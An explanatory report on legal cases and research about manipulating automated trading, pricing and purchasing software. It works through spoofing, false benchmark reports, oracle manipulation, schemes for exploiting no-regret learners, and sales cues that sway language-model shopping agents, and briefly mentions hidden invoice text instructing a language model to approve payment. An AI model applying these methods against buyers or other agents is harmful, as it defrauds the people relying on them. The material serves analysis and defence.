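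Webster wrote that she reached her conclusion "under tvil", or with doubt, and the court split three to two. Judge Tønder, who dissented with one colleague, thought that a trader who creates an artificial price purely to profit from it has no legitimate reason to do so. If the two traders had wanted to expose a flaw, they could have told the financial regulator. Instead they exploited it repeatedly until the exchange caught them. Tønder also rejected the idea that they had merely beaten a bad trader. A person who traded like this program would soon notice the losses and stop, but the program could not correct itself, so the mispricing went on for months. He was also not sure that only Timber Hill suffered. The head of derivatives at the bank DnB NOR had contacted the exchange several times, and swings in one of the shares had affected the bank's own products.

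The dissent is more convincing on this last point than the majority. When Webster found that the conduct fell within the ban, she said it could lead others to believe there was special interest in the shares. That is hard to reconcile with her later finding that it sent them no misleading signal. Her decision to acquit also depended heavily on the traders' small size, so a large firm that did the same thing across many shares could not count on being acquitted.

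### Spoofing programs that read the order book

Larsen and Veiby had to buy shares to move the price. A spoofer tries to move it with orders alone. Exchanges publish an order book, a list of all the current offers to buy and sell with their prices and quantities, and many trading programs use it to predict where the price will go next. A simple measure is

imbalance = quantity people offer to buy / (quantity they offer to buy + quantity they offer to sell)

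If traders are offering to buy 100 contracts and sell 100 near the current price, the imbalance, or buy orders as a share of the total, is 0.5. If another trader adds orders to buy 900 more, it rises to 1,000 / 1,100, or 0.91. A program that treats this as a sign of rising prices will buy at once or raise its own bid. The trader can then cancel the 900 before anyone accepts them.

Michael Coscia, a commodities trader from New Jersey, was the first person a US jury convicted under the ban on spoofing that Congress passed in 2010. In 2011 he had a programmer write software that placed a small order he wanted to fill and, on the other side of the market, much larger orders as decoys. To sell five copper contracts, for example, the software offered them slightly above the current price, then placed large buy orders at rising prices just below that offer. Other traders' programs responded to the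 apparent demand and bought the five contracts, and the software cancelled the large orders. It then used large sell orders in the same way to buy five contracts back for less.

A complete round took about two-thirds of a second, according to the federal appeals court that upheld the conviction in *United States v. Coscia* (2017). Coscia repeated it tens of thousands of times within a few months and made $1.4 million, or less than $100 per round.

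Coscia argued that his large orders were genuine because anyone could have accepted them before he cancelled them. Honest traders also cancel most of their orders when prices change, so cancellations alone prove little. Whether an order is illegal depends on what the trader intends when placing it. The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for decoys, and the trading records supported this testimony. On the Chicago exchanges, Coscia filled about 36 percent of his small orders but fewer than one in a thousand of his large ones. A judge sentenced him to three years in prison.

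Programs that read the order book are especially exposed to false orders because they react within milliseconds, so the orders need to stand only that long. A person watching a screen could hardly have seen Coscia's orders, let alone acted on them. Large orders are usually a sign of demand, so a program that ignored them all would lose the information in the genuine ones.

The rival café that orders 2,000 cartons of cups and then cancels is using Coscia's method on a supplier's pricing software, but more slowly. An exchange, however, records every order and cancellation under an account number, so investigators could calculate how often each kind of order he placed was filled. A cup supplier sees only the orders it receives. If the café spreads its orders over several suppliers, none may see enough cancellations to notice a pattern.

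### False reports to a benchmark price

A company that signs a multi-year contract for natural gas often agrees to pay the market price that a trade publication reports each month, plus or minus a fixed amount. This published price, called a benchmark price, saves the buyer and supplier from renegotiating every month. It also makes the purchase easy to automate, since software can look up the price, multiply it by the quantity and check the supplier's invoice against the result.

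In the United States around 2000, publications such as *Inside FERC's Gas Market Report* calculated natural gas prices by averaging deals that traders reported. Energy companies' trading desks voluntarily submitted the price and volume of their recent deals by phone, email or spreadsheet, and editors had no power to demand contracts or invoices. Many of these companies held positions that gained or lost value with the published price.

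Suppose traders report genuine deals for 400,000 units of gas at an average of $4.00. Another trader then invents a deal for 100,000 units at $4.50. If the publication weights each price by volume, it will report

(400,000 × $4.00 + 100,000 × $4.50) / 500,000 = $4.10

A factory that uses 300,000 units a month under a contract at the published price pays $30,000 more. Its software will approve the invoice because the invoice matches the benchmark exactly. If the trader's company sells two million units at that price, it gains $200,000. The invented deal costs the trader nothing, while getting the same average with real purchases would have meant paying 50 cents above the market for 100,000 units, or $50,000 extra.

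The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates the interstate gas trade, investigated after prices soared in California in 2000 and 2001. Its staff's *Final Report on Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003) found that false reporting was widespread, with traders inventing deals and altering the prices or volumes of real ones. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which polices US commodity markets, obtained a $5 million settlement from Dynegy and a partner company in December 2002. Larger settlements followed in 2003, including $20 million from El Paso and $28 million from Duke Energy's trading business.

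These penalties went to the government. Factories, hospitals and other buyers who believed they had overpaid had to bring their own lawsuits. The energy companies argued that federal regulation of the gas trade barred claims under state competition law, but in *ONEOK v. Learjet* (2015), more than a decade after the events, the US Supreme Court allowed those claims to proceed.

FERC responded in 2003 by asking companies that report prices to assign the reporting to staff who do not trade. This removes the most direct temptation to misreport, although the reporting staff still depend on what the traders tell them. Publishers can also ask both sides of a deal to report it and compare the two accounts. A deal invented by one trader would then have no matching report, though two companies that wanted the same result could still agree to report the same fake deal.

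Libor, an interest rate used in loans and other contracts worth trillions of dollars, had a similar weakness. Each day, large banks stated the rate at which they could borrow from one another, and the average set the benchmark. PBS's *UK Supreme Court quashes 2 bank traders' convictions* (2025) explains that traders tried to influence their own banks' figures because even small moves could raise their profits. During the 2008 financial crisis, the banks lent each other so little that they based their figures more on judgment than on actual loans.

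That judgment made the crime hard to prove, because investigators could not check an estimate against a receipt as they could an invented gas deal. In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions of Tom Hayes and Carlo Palombo because the trial judges' misdirections had kept the juries from properly considering whether the traders had been dishonest. The court did not declare the practice lawful. The Serious Fraud Office, which had brought the cases, decided against a retrial.

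### Mango Markets and the automated price source

Even when a program compiles a benchmark from actual trades, with no editor to lie to, a trader can distort it by trading. Mango Markets was an online platform where people traded cryptocurrency and borrowed against their holdings. Its code approved loans automatically. It valued customers' holdings using an oracle, an automated price source that collected prices from several outside exchanges.

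In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg opened two accounts on Mango and had one sell the other a large number of contracts whose value followed the price of MNGO, the platform's own token. He then bought MNGO on the outside exchanges. Few people traded the token, so his purchases raised its price more than tenfold within about half an hour, and the price source passed the new price on to Mango.

An example with invented numbers illustrates why this was profitable. Suppose one of Eisenberg's accounts buys contracts on 100 million tokens from the other at 4 cents each. If the price rises to 50 cents, the buying account shows a profit of $46 million and the selling account an equal loss. Eisenberg has no net gain yet, because he owns both accounts. But the code assesses each account separately and will lend against the profitable one. He can withdraw the loan, let the price collapse and abandon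 both accounts, leaving other customers with the loss.

Eisenberg withdrew about $110 million. He later returned $67 million under a settlement with the platform's users, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*. He admitted what he had done and called it a legal trading strategy.

A jury disagreed in 2024 and convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud, the federal crime of using electronic communications to defraud someone. In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian threw out all three convictions, for two reasons. He vacated the commodities verdicts because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district. That did not clear Eisenberg, and prosecutors could bring those charges again, as Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) points out.

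Judge Subramanian acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because he found no false statement. Prosecutors argued that by pressing the "borrow" button, Eisenberg had given the impression that his collateral was valuable. Subramanian answered that the platform had measured the value itself. He also did not think the button contained a promise to repay, since Mango had no terms of service and could just as well have labelled it "access collateral".

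The prosecutors have appealed. In a brief filed on December 22, 2025, they argue that the word "borrow" plainly implies repayment, and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. They also compare Mango's code to the software banks use to approve loans. The appeal appears still undecided as of early December 2026. Eisenberg is serving four years for an unrelated offence.

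The acquittal gives this kind of trading only limited protection. The law firm WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) distinguishes Eisenberg's conduct on Mango from his conduct on the outside exchanges. A platform's code can help decide what counts as deception on that platform, but it had no bearing on whether he had manipulated the price elsewhere, which the court judged by the effect on the wider market. The same distinction would apply to a seller who pushes up a public price to collect more under an automated contract. The buyer's software may permit the higher payment, but that does not make distorting the price lawful.

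### Quoine v B2C2 and the programmer's knowledge

Software sometimes accepts an absurd price even when nobody has manipulated the data. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal decided whether the seller in such a trade could keep the money.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and used its own program to keep offers available on it. In April 2017 its staff changed some passwords but neglected to update the program, which could no longer read prices from other exchanges and stopped making offers. With few offers left, Quoine's system wrongly calculated that certain customers who had borrowed to trade no longer had enough collateral. It automatically began buying the currency ether for them at the best available price to close their positions.

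The best offers left came from B2C2, a trading company. One of its founders, Maxime Boonen, had programmed its software to ask 10 bitcoin per ether whenever it had too little market data to calculate a sensible price. That was about 250 times the market rate of roughly 0.04 bitcoin. Quoine's system bought about 309 ether, worth some 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin, or about $3.7 million at the time. Quoine discovered this the next day and reversed the trades, but its own terms made completed trades irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

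Quoine relied on the law of mistake. Under the common law in Singapore and England, a court can set aside a contract if one side made a fundamental mistake and the other side knew about it. This test was hard to apply because two programs had made the contracts while the people responsible were unaware of them, and a program has no thoughts that a court can examine.

Four of the five judges looked at what Boonen, who had written the program, knew, because the programs only followed their instructions and no person had shaped the offer after those were written. They asked whether, at any time from writing the program until the trades, he had known that only someone acting under a mistake would accept a price of 10 bitcoin, and whether he had set the price to take advantage of such a mistake. He had chosen it mainly to protect B2C2 from trading on missing data, and he had not foreseen this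 chain of failures. The trades therefore stood, and Quoine was liable for reversing them.

Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He thought that any reasonable trader who learned of these prices would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, and that the law should not let B2C2 keep the proceeds just because nobody was watching. The majority's rule rewards inattention to some extent, because a seller who checks its trades as they happen may acquire knowledge that a less careful seller would lack. But Mance's rule would leave automated traders less certain that a completed sale was final.

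Under the majority's test, the outcome for a purchasing agent's owner depends on why the seller set the price. Suppose a cup supplier's program quotes $500 a carton to discourage orders whenever its stock data fail, and a café's software buys 40 cartons. The supplier may well be able to keep the $20,000. If the supplier's programmer chose $500 after noticing that the café's software accepts any price during an outage, the café has a much stronger case. But it would need evidence of what the programmer was thinking, such as emails or notes in the code, which the supplier holds. A maximum price in the café's software would have prevented the purchase either way. Quoine's system had no maximum price when it closed customers' positions.

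### Whether deceiving a machine counts as fraud

The latest US ruling on this question concerns programs that bought tokens automatically and lost $25 million in 12 seconds. In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno set a trap for these programs, which traders call sandwich bots. A sandwich bot watches for other people's pending purchases on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. It buys the same token first, which raises the price the other person pays, and sells immediately after that person's purchase. Bots can do this because the transactions are public (Pearl, 2026, *Judge Acquits Crypto Trading Brothers of Alleged Theft of $25 Million*).

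As bait, the brothers submitted orders to buy tokens that hardly anyone traded. The bots bought the tokens to resell at a profit. According to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, the brothers had also spent about $880,000 to set up 16 validators, accounts that help decide which transactions enter the ledger. A bug in widely used software let them see the bots' orders early and rearrange them. They replaced their own buy orders with sell orders, so the bots paid for the brothers' tokens and then had nobody to sell them to.

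DL News reported that prosecutors called both the switch and an invalid digital signature deceptions. The defence replied that the bait transactions contained no promise of any particular order. After a jury failed to agree in 2025, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted the brothers on November 16, 2026. She found no false statement in the transactions, which also "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. She wrote that the signature only identified which validator was proposing a block of transactions. Clarke said she was not deciding whether the conduct was moral or broke some other law.

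She and Subramanian both acquitted because they found that the defendants had communicated nothing false. Neither acquittal means that a lie is lawful when only a program reads it. A borrower who enters a false income on a bank's website has made a false statement, even if software approves the loan.

English law once left more doubt about such a lie. The older offences required deception, and judges and legal writers generally took this to mean that a human mind had to believe something untrue. Someone who typed false details into a website might therefore escape a charge of deception if no employee ever read them. The Fraud Act 2006 removed the problem by concentrating on what the defendant does. Fraud by false representation requires a person to

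- make a representation that is untrue or misleading,
- know that it is, or might be, untrue or misleading,
- act dishonestly, and
- intend to make a gain or to cause someone a loss or a risk of loss.

The offence does not require anyone to believe the representation, or the fraud to succeed. Under section 2(5), a person can make a representation by submitting it to a system or device designed to receive, convey or respond to communications, "with or without human intervention". A cup supplier that understates its stock to get an early order could therefore commit fraud as soon as the figure enters the café's software.

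The Act also covers implied statements and statements about a person's own intentions. A rival café that orders 2,000 cartons implies that it means to buy them. If it always planned to cancel, prosecutors could argue that the order was a false representation, though the café could try to defend itself by citing the supplier's free-cancellation policy. Prosecutors would have more trouble with conduct like Larsen's and Veiby's, because someone who buys ten shares implies a willingness to buy them, and both traders were willing. Hidden text that tells a language model to approve an invoice raises another difficulty, because an instruction is not obviously a statement that can be true or false. The rest of the invoice may well contain such a statement, for example that the sender delivered the goods.

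In shares, futures and wholesale energy, financial regulators can use rules against manipulation as well as fraud law. Some of these rules also cover commodities that people buy for use. A false report about the price of coffee beans may fall under US commodity law, because traders buy and sell coffee futures. Other laws have to cover false reports about the price of paper cups, which have no futures market.

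| Conduct | Shares, futures and major commodities | Ordinary goods |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a false price or quantity | Bans on false reporting and manipulation | Fraud law; the buyer may also cancel the contract or claim damages for misrepresentation |
| Placing orders one intends to cancel | Bans on spoofing or manipulation | Fraud law if the order implied a false intention; otherwise mostly the seller's cancellation terms |
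| Making real trades only to move a price | Bans on manipulation, with exceptions that differ by country | Usually lawful, unless it breaks competition law |
| Presenting a true offer in a misleading way | Rules on marketing financial products | Consumer law for household buyers; weaker rules on advertising to businesses |

Unlike fraud law, consumer law can apply to a seller who was not dishonest. Many countries also ban fake reviews. But in the EU and the UK, the usual test is whether a practice would mislead an average consumer into a decision they would not otherwise have made. A product page might be clear to a person and still lead a purchasing agent to the wrong choice. Courts have not settled whether a shopper who relied on the agent can complain about that page.

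A business buyer usually cannot use consumer law. The café chain whose cup supplier misreports its stock would have to notice the pattern itself, because no exchange records every order for cups and no surveillance software flags manipulation. It would then have to prove that the supplier knew the figure was false and pay its own lawyer, over a loss of a few hundred dollars a year.

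## How suppliers and rivals exploit algorithms that learn from prices

Timber Hill's share-trading program followed a fixed rule, so it repeated the same mistake for months. Purchasing software can instead learn by recording what each choice earned and favouring the choices that have done best, which lets it correct many mistakes without human help. But a supplier who knows roughly how the software learns can control the results it learns from, for example by selling cheaply until the software favours that supplier and then raising the price.

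### How a no-regret algorithm learns

Suppose a carton of cups is worth $50 to the café chain. The supplier adds delivery fees and surcharges after the order, so the software must decide whether to buy before the full cost is known. It starts with a 50 percent chance of buying, and the odds in favour of buying double for every $5 the chain would have gained so far by buying every time.

| Week | Full cost | Gain from buying | Chance that the software buys | Average gain |
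|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | $10 | 50% | $5.00 |
| 2 | $45 | $5 | 80% | $4.00 |
| 3 | $55 | −$5 | 89% | −$4.44 |
| 4 | $40 | $10 | 80% | $8.00 |
| 5 | $45 | $5 | 94% | $4.71 |

Buying every week would have gained $25, and the software gains about $17 on average. The difference of about $8 is its regret. In general, if *r*(*i*, *t*) is the reward from option *i* in round *t*, and *c*(*t*) is the option the software chose, then after *T* rounds

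regret = max over *i* of Σ *r*(*i*, *t*) − Σ *r*(*c*(*t*), *t*)

The first sum is what the best single option would have earned if the software had chosen it every time. A no-regret algorithm is a learning rule whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero over time for every possible sequence of prices. In the example, if the cost stays at $45, total regret after 50 weeks is still about $8, or 16 cents a week. To guarantee that average regret shrinks this way, the designer has to make the software react more weakly to each result the longer it will run.

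The guarantee prevents a no-regret buyer from losing much money overall, because never buying is one of the options its results are compared with. However, the comparison includes only fixed choices. A buyer that should have bought for six months and then stopped may have no regret at all, even if it kept buying and lost everything it had gained.

### Luring the buyer with free goods

*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) works out how much a seller can gain from this weakness. In the model, a seller offers a buyer one item in each of *T* rounds, and the item's value to the buyer varies randomly each round. The buyer chooses a bid, and the seller decides which bids win and how much to charge, up to the amount of the bid. The seller can change these rules every round, and the buyer learns the price only after bidding.

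The attack works on "mean-based" learners, which almost always choose the option with the best total so far. Formally, if one option's total is more than *γT* below another's, the algorithm chooses it with probability at most *γ*, where *γ* approaches zero as *T* grows. Many standard no-regret algorithms are mean-based, including common versions of EXP3 and Multiplicative Weights, the family that the café's rule belongs to. The buyer keeps separate totals for each value the item can have.

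In the paper's main example, scaled here to dollars and 1,200 rounds, a carton is worth $25 to the buyer in half the rounds, $50 in a quarter and $100 in the other quarter. A seller who charges a steady price can earn at most $30,000, for instance by selling all 1,200 cartons at $25. Suppose the seller instead accepts only bids of $100, but charges nothing for the first 600 rounds and the full $100 after that.

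| Value of a carton | Rounds 1–600, free | Rounds 601–800, at $100 | Rounds 801–1,200, at $100 | Buyer's final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | +$7,500 | −$7,500 | Stops buying | $0 |
| $50 | +$7,500 | −$2,500 | −$5,000 | $0 |
| $100 | +$15,000 | $0 | $0 | $15,000 |

When a carton is worth $25, the buyer loses $75 on each purchase after round 600, but keeps buying until the losses have used up its earlier gains. When a carton is worth $50, those gains last until the final round, so it keeps buying throughout. The seller earns $20,000 in rounds 601 to 800, when the buyer takes every carton, and another $20,000 afterwards, when the buyer takes half of them. The $40,000 total is a third more than the seller could earn at any steady price.

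The seller can collect almost all of the $60,000 the cartons are worth to the buyer by offering more bids, each with its own carefully timed free and expensive periods. Braverman and colleagues showed that the seller can fix this schedule before the first round and use the same one whatever the goods are worth. The seller doesn't need to know the buyer's exact algorithm, only that it is mean-based.

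*Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023) extends the upper limit on a seller's revenue to cases with several buyers. On average, the seller cannot earn more per round than the item is worth to the buyer who values it most.

### Learning rules that resist the lure

A buyer can defend itself by never bidding more than the goods are worth. The free cartons then can't lead it to bid $100 for something worth $25. But a seller can still gain by lowering its minimum price over time. Suppose it accepts only bids of $50 for the first 400 rounds, then also accepts $25, and charges each buyer its bid.

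When a carton is worth $50, the buyer switches to the lower bid as soon as it starts winning. When a carton is worth $100, the buyer gains $50 a round from the higher bid and could gain $75 a round from the lower one after round 400. But because the lower bid wins nothing for the first 400 rounds, its total gain doesn't catch up until round 1,200. The buyer therefore pays $50 to the end for cartons it could get for $25, and the seller earns $35,000 in all.

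Braverman and colleagues also designed a no-regret algorithm that protects the buyer better. It compares the buyer's results with those of fixed bids and with what the buyer would have earned by acting as if the goods were worth less. In the first example, a buyer for whom a carton is worth $50 would notice that it could have kept $5,000 of the gains by acting as it does when a carton is worth $25 and stopping in round 800. Against this algorithm, no schedule earns the seller noticeably more than the best steady price.

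| How the buyer learns | Most the seller can earn in the example |
|---|---|
| Mean-based, with any bid allowed | Almost $60,000 |
| Mean-based, never bidding above the value | About $35,000 |
| Also compares itself with its behaviour at lower values | About $30,000 |

*From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) looks for no-regret algorithms that several bidders can use to defend themselves against an auctioneer who changes the auction from round to round.

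### Buyers who teach a seller to charge less

A buyer can exploit a seller's pricing algorithm in much the same way, by refusing prices it would be willing to pay. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, point out that a no-regret seller is easy to exploit. If the buyer accepts only very low prices, a very low price is the best fixed price in the seller's records, and an algorithm that learns better will offer it sooner.

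Suppose a cup supplier's software opens at $60 a carton, cuts the price by 5 percent after each refusal and leaves it unchanged after each sale. The café needs one carton a week for a year and can buy the same cups elsewhere for $50. An honest café, refusing only prices above $50, would refuse four times, then pay $48.87 and save $54 over the year. A patient café does best by refusing 22 times, then paying $19.41 for the remaining 30 weeks, which saves $918.

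Refusing this often pays only if the café can count on buying later. If there is a 20 percent chance each week that the supplier will withdraw the offer, a saving next week is worth only 80 percent as much as one now. Amin and colleagues add up these weights to get the buyer's "horizon", roughly the number of rounds that matter to it:

*T*<sub>γ</sub> = 1 + *γ* + *γ*² + … + *γ*<sup>*T*−1</sup>

Here *γ* is the value of a dollar gained one round later. The table gives the café's best strategy for three values.

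| *γ* | Horizon in weeks | Refusals | Price the café then pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 22 | $19.41 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 8 | $39.81 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | $46.43 |

Amin and colleagues proved that against a buyer who plans this well, every pricing algorithm can lose an amount at least proportional to the buyer's horizon. If the buyer values future gains as much as present ones, the seller's loss grows with the number of rounds, and no algorithm can bring the average loss per round down to zero. An advertiser who must fill slots before a film opens gains little from holding back because its horizon is short, while a café that will need cups for years can gain more.

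Sellers can reduce the loss by making buyers give up more purchases to mislead the algorithm. Smaller price cuts do this by increasing the number of purchases a buyer must give up for each dollar off. Another of the paper's algorithms tests every price for a set number of rounds, then uses the best one for the rest of the phase. Longer tests make a dishonest buyer give up more purchases. A supplier with many customers can more simply set each customer's price using only the other customers' responses, so that a customer gains nothing for itself by refusing a fair offer.

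### Project Nessie

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law, alleges that Amazon built an algorithm, code-named Project Nessie, to get other online shops' repricing software to raise prices. According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2023), Amazon's early experiments showed that "in many cases competitors match us at the higher price".

Amazon's Nessie algorithm allegedly predicted, for each product, whether the shop with the lowest price would follow an increase. When that was likely, Amazon raised its price, waited for the other shop's software to copy the increase, and kept selling at the new price. The FTC says Amazon thought the risk of being temporarily more expensive was worth taking if rivals followed at least 20 percent of the time.

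An invented example shows why such a low success rate could be enough. A shop sells 1,000 kettles a week at a profit of $5 each. It raises the price by $2 and, before any rival reacts, sells only 600 in a week, so its profit falls by $800, from $5,000 to $4,200. If no rival follows, the shop reverses the increase. If the rivals follow, it sells 950 a week at a profit of $7 each, earning $1,650 a week more than at the old price. With a 20 percent chance that they follow, the average gain is $330 for each week the higher price then lasts, so three weeks are enough to outweigh the $800 loss.

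According to the FTC, Amazon calculated that its Nessie pricing algorithm added more than $1 billion in profit from 2016 through 2018, including $334 million in 2018, even though Amazon sold fewer items. In April 2018, Nessie set the prices of more than 8 million items that customers bought for almost $194 million. Amazon allegedly paused Nessie during Prime Day and the Christmas season, when the press paid more attention to prices, and stopped using it in 2019 as regulators' scrutiny grew. The FTC says that in January 2022 a senior executive asked about turning "our old friend Nessie" back on.

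Amazon disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Tim Doyle, told Fortune (2023) that the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" an old pricing algorithm. In a fuller statement that Courthouse News published, he said Nessie was meant to stop Amazon's price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low. He said it ran on a subset of products and did not work as intended, and that Amazon scrapped it years ago. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the profits the FTC cites from Amazon's own records, and with its claim that Nessie raised prices on goods Amazon was already selling at a profit. But the FTC chose which documents to present in its complaint, and the court has not yet decided which account is true.

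Amazon also argued that it had only set its own prices, and that competitors may lawfully match each other's prices if they have no agreement. Judge John Chun let the claim proceed in his *Sealed Order on Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss & Plaintiffs’ Motion to Bifurcate* (2024). He accepted that parallel pricing alone is legal, but he applied precedent under which it can be unfair if a company acts with an anticompetitive purpose or has no independent, legitimate business reason. He found that the FTC's allegations, if true, were enough to show such a purpose.

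The same order found no deception under New Jersey's consumer law, because the complaint identified no specific promise to offer the lowest prices. New Jersey and Pennsylvania rewrote their claims around Nessie, but Chun dismissed those too in his *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Counts XIV, XV, and XIX* (2025). As in the cryptocurrency cases, a misleading effect on other people's software did not count as a false statement.

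Judge Chun is due to hear the FTC's case against Amazon without a jury in Seattle from March 29, 2027, and both sides have filed their final pretrial answers, according to Rhodes's *Price Fixing* (2026). The date may change, as Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports a dispute over whether to postpone the 2027 trials after a California judge called a January start for that state's trial unrealistic.

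A purchasing agent that compares prices across shops would not notice a scheme like this. Once the rivals have followed the seller's price, every shop shows a similar price and the offer looks fair. Some of the shops are copying the seller whose price the agent is checking, so they are not the independent sources they appear to be.

### Where the theory fits real purchasing

Online advertising comes closest to the models. Software bids for thousands of slots a day, the auctioneer can change its minimum prices without publishing the formula, and many auctions have only one bidder. Braverman and colleagues cite evidence that most advertisers' bids on Bing are consistent with no-regret learning.

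Learning from results can also protect such bidders. In a second-price auction, the winner pays only the second-highest bid, so an advertiser can safely bid what a slot is worth. The FTC and 22 states sued Amazon on August 31, 2026, alleging that it secretly inflated prices in its advertising auctions (FTC (2026)). They claim that for seven years it charged winners their full bid instead of the second price (Stanciuc (2026), *The FTC says Amazon charged advertisers the wrong price*). Amazon replies that the FTC doesn't understand the business (Adams (2026), *Amazon’s ad auction surcharges secretly bilked brands of billions, FTC alleges*). If the allegation is true, software that trusted the stated rule would have kept overpaying, while software that learned from its actual charges would have had reason to bid less.

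The theory fits ordinary goods badly. The café chain buys 144 cartons a year, so the 1,200-round scheme would take more than eight years, and the supplier would give away cups for the first four. Cups, unlike advertising slots, can be stored, so the chain could fill a warehouse during the free period and stop ordering once the price rose. If the software sees the full price before it commits, it can also refuse to pay $100 for a carton worth $25.

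Competition removes most of the remaining profit. Suppose another supplier sells the same cartons for $30 throughout, and the software keeps a total for that option too. The software switches to the second supplier once the first supplier's average price since round 1 exceeds $30, around round 857. The scheme now earns about $22,900, less than the $30,000 from a steady price of $25. Even the best possible schedule could earn at most about $33,000.

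Having to know the buyer's algorithm is less of an obstacle, because the lure works on a family of common algorithms. A supplier can also test how the software reacts, as Amazon allegedly did with its rivals' prices.

The lure is most practical where the buyer learns about quality only after paying. Many companies rate suppliers by their average record. A supplier with 100 deliveries, all on time, can make the next 11 late before its average falls below 90 percent. If the best alternative scores 90 percent, the software will keep ordering from the first supplier throughout. If the software counted only the last 20 deliveries, that supplier would fall behind after the third late one. But a short record would also let a bad supplier restore a perfect score with only 20 good deliveries.

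### Language models in repeated dealings

An agent built on a language model doesn't necessarily base its choices on a running total, so the proofs about mean-based learners don't apply to it directly. No one appears to have published an experiment testing whether a seller can exploit such a buyer by offering good terms for a long time and then bad ones. The closest evidence comes from language models acting as sellers.

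In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026), 11 language models competed against three simple pricing programs to sell to 24 simulated customers over about 80 rounds. The models had to infer each customer's preferences from which offers won, and they wrote notes on each customer for later use. Between rounds 31 and 40, half the customers changed what they wanted without warning.

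Some of the models that learned fastest adapted worst to the later change. GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5 raised their share of sales by 46 and 40 percentage points in the first 30 rounds. After the change, their shares fell an average of 19 points below their peak and did not recover. Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered fastest. Thompson Sampling, a learning rule from 1933, out-earned nine of the 21 model configurations tested.

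A seller could exploit this slow adjustment after a long stable period by luring buyers with low prices and then raising them. But the customers in this test changed at random and were not trying to mislead anyone, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models. A buyer's agent also has an advantage over the sellers in the test if it can see each price before it pays. Most language models would notice a jump from free to $100, whatever they had recorded about the supplier. A fee that rose by 1 percent a month, or a slow decline in quality, would be much harder to notice.

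## How wording, badges and the order of options change a model's choice

A supplier can influence a language model without lying to it or giving it an instruction. Suppose two suppliers offer the café chain the same cups at $50 a carton, and one truthfully adds "our best-selling cup" to its listing. If the chain's agent then always picks that supplier, the chain loses nothing while the prices are equal, but it overpays if the supplier raises its price and still gets the order.

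### What a sales phrase is worth

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how far a seller could raise its price this way. They created six pairs of headphone listings and six pairs of coffee machine listings, matching the two products in each pair on price, star rating, number of ratings and specifications. They added a one-sentence cue to one product's description and asked a model which product it would recommend. Then they raised the price of the product with the cue in steps until it cost 26 percent more than the other. The cue appeared on each product, and in each position, equally often. They ran 113,472 trials on seven models.

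A cue's price-equivalent is how much more expensive the product can be made before the cue stops winning the model's choice half the time. If *S*(*g*) is the share of choices the product wins when it costs *g* percent more than its twin, then

price-equivalent = the smallest *g* at which *S*(*g*) is 1/2 or less

When one of two matched pairs of headphones priced at $130 carried the sentence "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers", GPT-4o chose that pair in all 144 trials at equal price. The sentence's price-equivalent was 12.9 percent, so the model would still choose that pair about half the time if its price rose to $146.77 and the other pair stayed at $130.

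The seller would probably charge less than $146.77. Suppose it earns $30 on each sale at $130. At that price, adding the sentence raises its share of sales from half to all, which raises its average earnings per shopper from $15 to $30. At $146.77 its share falls back to half, and it earns about $23 per shopper. If it still won 90 percent of sales at $138, it would earn about $34 per shopper, and its buyers would be paying $8 more than they needed to.

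The table gives GPT-4o's results for headphones.

| Sentence added | Share of choices at equal price | Price-equivalent | Extra on a $130 product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% | $2 |
| "Each unit has a printed serial number on the housing." | 99% | 2.0% | $3 |
| The 10,000-customer claim, against a neutral sentence of similar length | At least 95% | 10.6% | $14 |
| The 10,000-customer claim, against no sentence | 100% | 12.9% | $17 |
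| "Recommended by audio experts." | 100% | 19.8% | $26 |
| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | 100% | 21.4% | $28 |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it.", against "1 out of 10 buyers returns it." | 72% | 22.3% | $29 |

The first six cues look almost equally strong when prices are equal, but their price-equivalents range from 1.6 to 21.4 percent. If two products don't otherwise differ, even a remark about a serial number can determine which one the model chooses, but a 2 percent price difference is enough to cancel that effect. A test at equal prices would also rank the scarcity claim above the last cue in the table, even though the last cue is worth about fourteen times as much to the seller.

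Five of the seven models, including GPT-4o, date from 2024. The newest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was much harder to sway. Its price-equivalent was 1.8 percent for the 10,000-customer claim, 1.6 percent for the experts' recommendation and 8.0 percent for the 100,000-customer claim. When prices were equal, it chose the product with "only a few left" just 19 percent of the time.

A high price-equivalent can also mean that a model gives little weight to price. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing the best-seller at more than double the price, but it also chose the more expensive of two identical products almost half the time when neither had a cue. Insensitivity to price doesn't explain the gap between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, because both almost never chose the more expensive of two identical products when the prices differed by 10 percent.

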